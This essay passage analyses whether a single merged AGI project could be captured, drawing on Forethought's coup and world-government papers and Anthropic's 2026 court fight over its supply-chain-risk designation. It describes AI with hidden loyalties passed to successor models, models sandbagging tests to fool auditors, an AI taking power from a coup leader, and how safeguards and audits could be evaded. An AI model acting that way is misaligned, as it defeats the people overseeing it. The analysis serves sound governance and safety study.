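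## Who would control the project, and could it be captured?

A single project could stay ahead of its rivals, use its time well and build an AI system that does exactly what its controllers want. The controllers might then use the system to take power. Good safety work doesn't remove this danger, because a system that reliably obeys is also more useful to someone planning a coup.

### How a merger concentrates power

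Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note on a merged western project gives three reasons to expect more concentrated power. One is that rival companies have a motive to expose misconduct at an AI developer, and employ many of the people who could recognise it. After a merger, those people would all work for the same project. The merger would also end the competition that gives developers a commercial reason to show that their systems serve the public and aren't biased towards their makers.

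The rest of the world would probably get worse AI, too. Competing companies sell better models sooner and more cheaply because a rival will if they don't, while a monopoly can keep its best systems for itself. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to do far more than chatbots can, so people without access to them would lose much of their influence over events.

The project would also grow closer to the government, because a president can give more attention to a single project than to each of five. The project would gain some of the state's resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to resist the other.

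How much a merger would increase the concentration of power depends on what would happen without one. If one company were about to pull far ahead of its competitors, power would become concentrated anyway.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. If AI could do these people's jobs, their refusal would matter much less.

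One route to capture is AI that is openly loyal to the people in charge. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. A single project would make this somewhat more likely, since its head would probably depend on the president, but a president could make the same demand of several companies.

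An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve the public while working for one person, most likely an executive of the project that built it. Once AI systems do most AI research, one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next without human involvement. Merging AI projects into one would make a hidden loyalty harder to discover because fewer outsiders would have the skill to look for it. Davidson and his co-authors advise armies to buy AI from several suppliers, but this would offer little protection if every supplier had to start from the same project's model.

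A single project would make the third route, exclusive access, much more likely. A few people could use AI far more capable than anyone else's to outmanoeuvre their opponents. If there were several developers, each could use its AI to help expose or resist the others, and each would have to sell good models to keep its customers. Davidson and his co-authors think a government merger could give a project a lead of many years. In their fictional example, Project Prometheus, the director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, hides his control in later systems and finally deposes the president. The government set up this project, which shows how a publicly owned project could still come under an insider's control.

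The story doesn't show how likely a coup is, and its authors think the risk is serious even if several companies are developing AGI. They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to "coup-proof" any single project they create.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a private developer can refuse its government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for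 autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

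The department used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains why the results differed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) gives more of the appeals court's reasoning.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
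| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic could change Claude so that it failed to do authorised work, and bad motives weren't necessary |
| What was at stake | A ban across federal agencies, and on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Claude's use in the department and in contractors' work for it |

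Because it lost in Washington, Anthropic remains shut out of Defense Department work. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

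### What a company's refusal can achieve

The dispute could mean that a government will press any developer it depends on, whoever owns it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed by May to supply the department's classified systems. So a separate company can refuse, and the government can still get what it wants from others.

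The government's supporters also question whether a company should have that power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. It is weaker if the law hasn't caught up with the technology, which Anthropic says is the case for surveillance.

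On the other reading, the dispute shows the value of having a developer outside the government. Anthropic could publish its objections, sue and rely on income from its other customers. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The head of a government project who refused the same request would probably lose the job, and if the project were secret, the public might never hear why.

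The second reading is the stronger argument against a merger, but it is easy to overstate. Anthropic's limits on the department were only contractual. The California court found that the company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. Anthropic could refuse a new contract, which is much easier than stopping misuse already under way. Its refusal also mattered less to the government because it had competitors. If it had been the only developer, refusing would have given it far more influence, but it would also have given the government a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

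The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage developers from training AI to refuse to help with coups, a protection Davidson and his co-authors want. The majority of the judges accepted that restrictions built into a model can help make its developer a supply-chain risk. The ruling concerned work the department considered authorised, so it might not cover a model that refused an illegal order. But a supplier that wants military contracts may now hesitate to build in any refusals.

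### When a project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if a project kept control of its AI and nobody else could catch up. The project's board would be the most obvious candidate to have the final say on the AI's rules, including when they were unclear or needed changing. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could become stronger than every existing state. It would then be a world government in practice, and other governments would have only the power it left them.

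Whether the project could become too powerful for outsiders to stop depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and whether the project needs outsiders such as chip manufacturers. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become that powerful, because its own government could monitor and seize it. Other countries could threaten a national project with war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition's project would be harder to stop, because the coalition would be stronger and might include the whole chip supply chain.

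They nevertheless prefer a coalition, because its members could check one another, as in MacAskill's alliance. They accept a somewhat greater chance of a world government because they think a coalition would produce a better one. They would restrict full membership to democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global vote. In a survey of 24 countries that they cite, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

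MacAskill and Hadshar's most contentious argument compares how many people would have a say. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten more. By this measure, a coalition looks almost as good as global democracy. But it would still exclude most of humanity, who could reasonably reject a measure that makes their exclusion look small. MacAskill and Hadshar partly answer this objection by proposing to offer outsiders benefits and promises like those MacAskill's alliance would give countries in good standing.

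They want the arrangement to be temporary because nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people may do it better later with AI's help. Voting shares would stay fixed in the meantime, since a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its votes. But an end date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. By then the project's managers might be strong enough to ignore it, and the weaker members would have little bargaining power left, as the Intelsat comparison suggested.

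### Who could switch the safeguards off?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became immensely powerful, and they have seen no plan they consider nearly robust enough. A company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive, but a monopoly does so only because of a policy that its leaders can change.

**Shared control of weights and data centres.** MacAskill's split key would not protect a model while it was running, so the allies would have to rely on their kill switches. The threat to use them would be strongest early on, when the host government still needed the allies' chips and couldn't use advanced AI to disable the switches. The allies would also hesitate to destroy something so valuable over an ambiguous violation. Splitting the key also wouldn't protect the members from a model that was secretly loyal to one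 of its builders, because they might all agree to unlock it.

Requiring a supermajority vote for major decisions would restrain a director who respected the rule. One who didn't could call a major decision routine, or act first and ask for approval later. The rule would be harder to evade if the project trained its AI to refuse certain orders without proof that the members had approved them, because the director would then have to change the model as well as break the treaty. But the staff who trained the model could leave the refusal out, so the members would have to inspect the model before relying on it.

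**Outside audit.** The head of the project could exclude auditors by citing security, and a president could classify their findings. Auditors who are let in might still fail. Davidson and his co-authors warn that they may have weaker AI than the project, or too little access to the model's internal workings and training data. A model with a hidden loyalty might also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Audits have to start before AI systems take over most of the research, because otherwise auditors may be examining a model whose predecessors were already compromised.

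Several groups of auditors would be more likely than one to find a hidden loyalty. Suppose that five groups each have an independent 40 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If a merger left only one group with the necessary skill, the chance would fall to 40 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because groups that use the same methods tend to miss the same things. A government could preserve some of the benefit by paying for independent teams and giving them full access, as long as those teams had AI nearly as good as the project's.

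**A project restricted to initial training.** Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that does only safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It would have to give several private companies models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. This design is the most promising of the four safeguards, because the companies would keep skilled staff outside the project and would complain at once if it stopped sharing new models.

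The project's leaders could still end the sharing by declaring their newest model too dangerous to release. They might be right, which would make it hard for anyone to object. Even an ordinary delay could give them exclusive access. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up research. The law would have to specify how close to the best model a "nearly as good" one must be.

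This safeguard would also bring back part of the race. Companies can add dangerous abilities after the initial training, and much of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 was reinforcement learning, which usually comes after that stage. If the private companies did that work, the project would control the size of the original model but not how quickly they built on it.

Emergencies would weaken all four safeguards. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). A president could most easily remove a safeguard during a war.

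Davidson and his co-authors are more hopeful. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argue that nobody could remove all of them alone and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. Today's leaders also don't know who will end up in control, so each has a reason to support limits on whoever does. That reason will disappear once one of them is clearly winning.

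### If the alternative is one powerful company

Supporters of a public project can answer that keeping the companies separate may only delay the concentration of power. Training costs are rising, and the first company to automate AI research might leave the others behind, in which case the choice would be between a public monopoly and a private one.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a public project to one run by a company. Shareholders and boards supervise companies, but nobody designed or tested that system for governing political power. A company would probably make its AI answer to its chief executive or board. The chief executive could mislead the board, win over the largest shareholders or simply stop obeying them. Even if all went well, the company's main owners would rule on behalf of a small part of society. Elected governments have a much better claim to such power and long experience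 of limiting it. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that a government would take over a company that came close to AGI, so it would be better to plan a public project in advance than to create one hastily.

This is a strong argument if only one developer will remain. While there are several, it leaves out an advantage of private ownership that MacAskill and Hadshar themselves describe. The state is stronger than any company and can stop one that tries to seize power. If the state runs the project, there may be nobody strong enough to stop the state. Public accountability also depends on the public knowing what the project is doing. A project that kept its abilities secret from voters and most of Congress, as the Manhattan Project did, would lose much of what makes a public body preferable.

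### Losing control of AI or of the government

People who agree about all these mechanisms can still disagree about a merger because they fear different outcomes. In the earlier example, a merger lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by four percentage points and raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship by five, which made it a bad trade if the two outcomes were equally terrible. Someone who considered the dictatorship half as bad would count the five points as two and a half and favour the merger. Davidson and his co-authors give a reason not to discount the dictatorship in this way, since a ruler with loyal AI might stay in power indefinitely and no longer need anyone's support.

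The danger of capture is also connected to the danger of losing control of AI. A person who seized power with AI would have to trust it, and might already have replaced the people who could notice that it had aims of its own. Davidson and his co-authors describe a coup whose leader takes power and then loses it to the AI. Anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI therefore has a reason to worry about capture as well. Racing increases both dangers, because it takes time to protect AI systems from misuse by a company's own leaders, and Hadshar and Davidson expect hurried companies to neglect that work along with the rest of safety.

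Experiments could narrow the disagreement. One team could give a model a harmless hidden loyalty, and auditors with weaker AI could try to find it. If they usually succeeded, people who oppose a merger because of secret loyalties should worry less. If they usually failed, supporters would have to explain how anyone could trust the project's systems. Supporters should also become less confident if several competing companies kept more capable models under control without long delays. If control kept getting harder and regulation couldn't slow the companies down, opponents would have to take a merger more seriously.

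How governments behave is also evidence. If the appeals court rehears Anthropic's case and rules for the company, and the Defense Department complies, a separate developer will look like a better check on the state, although the government's compliance would also be a reason to trust it with a project. If the designation stands, other companies will have learned that they can lose the military's business by refusing, even when a court accepts that their intentions are good.
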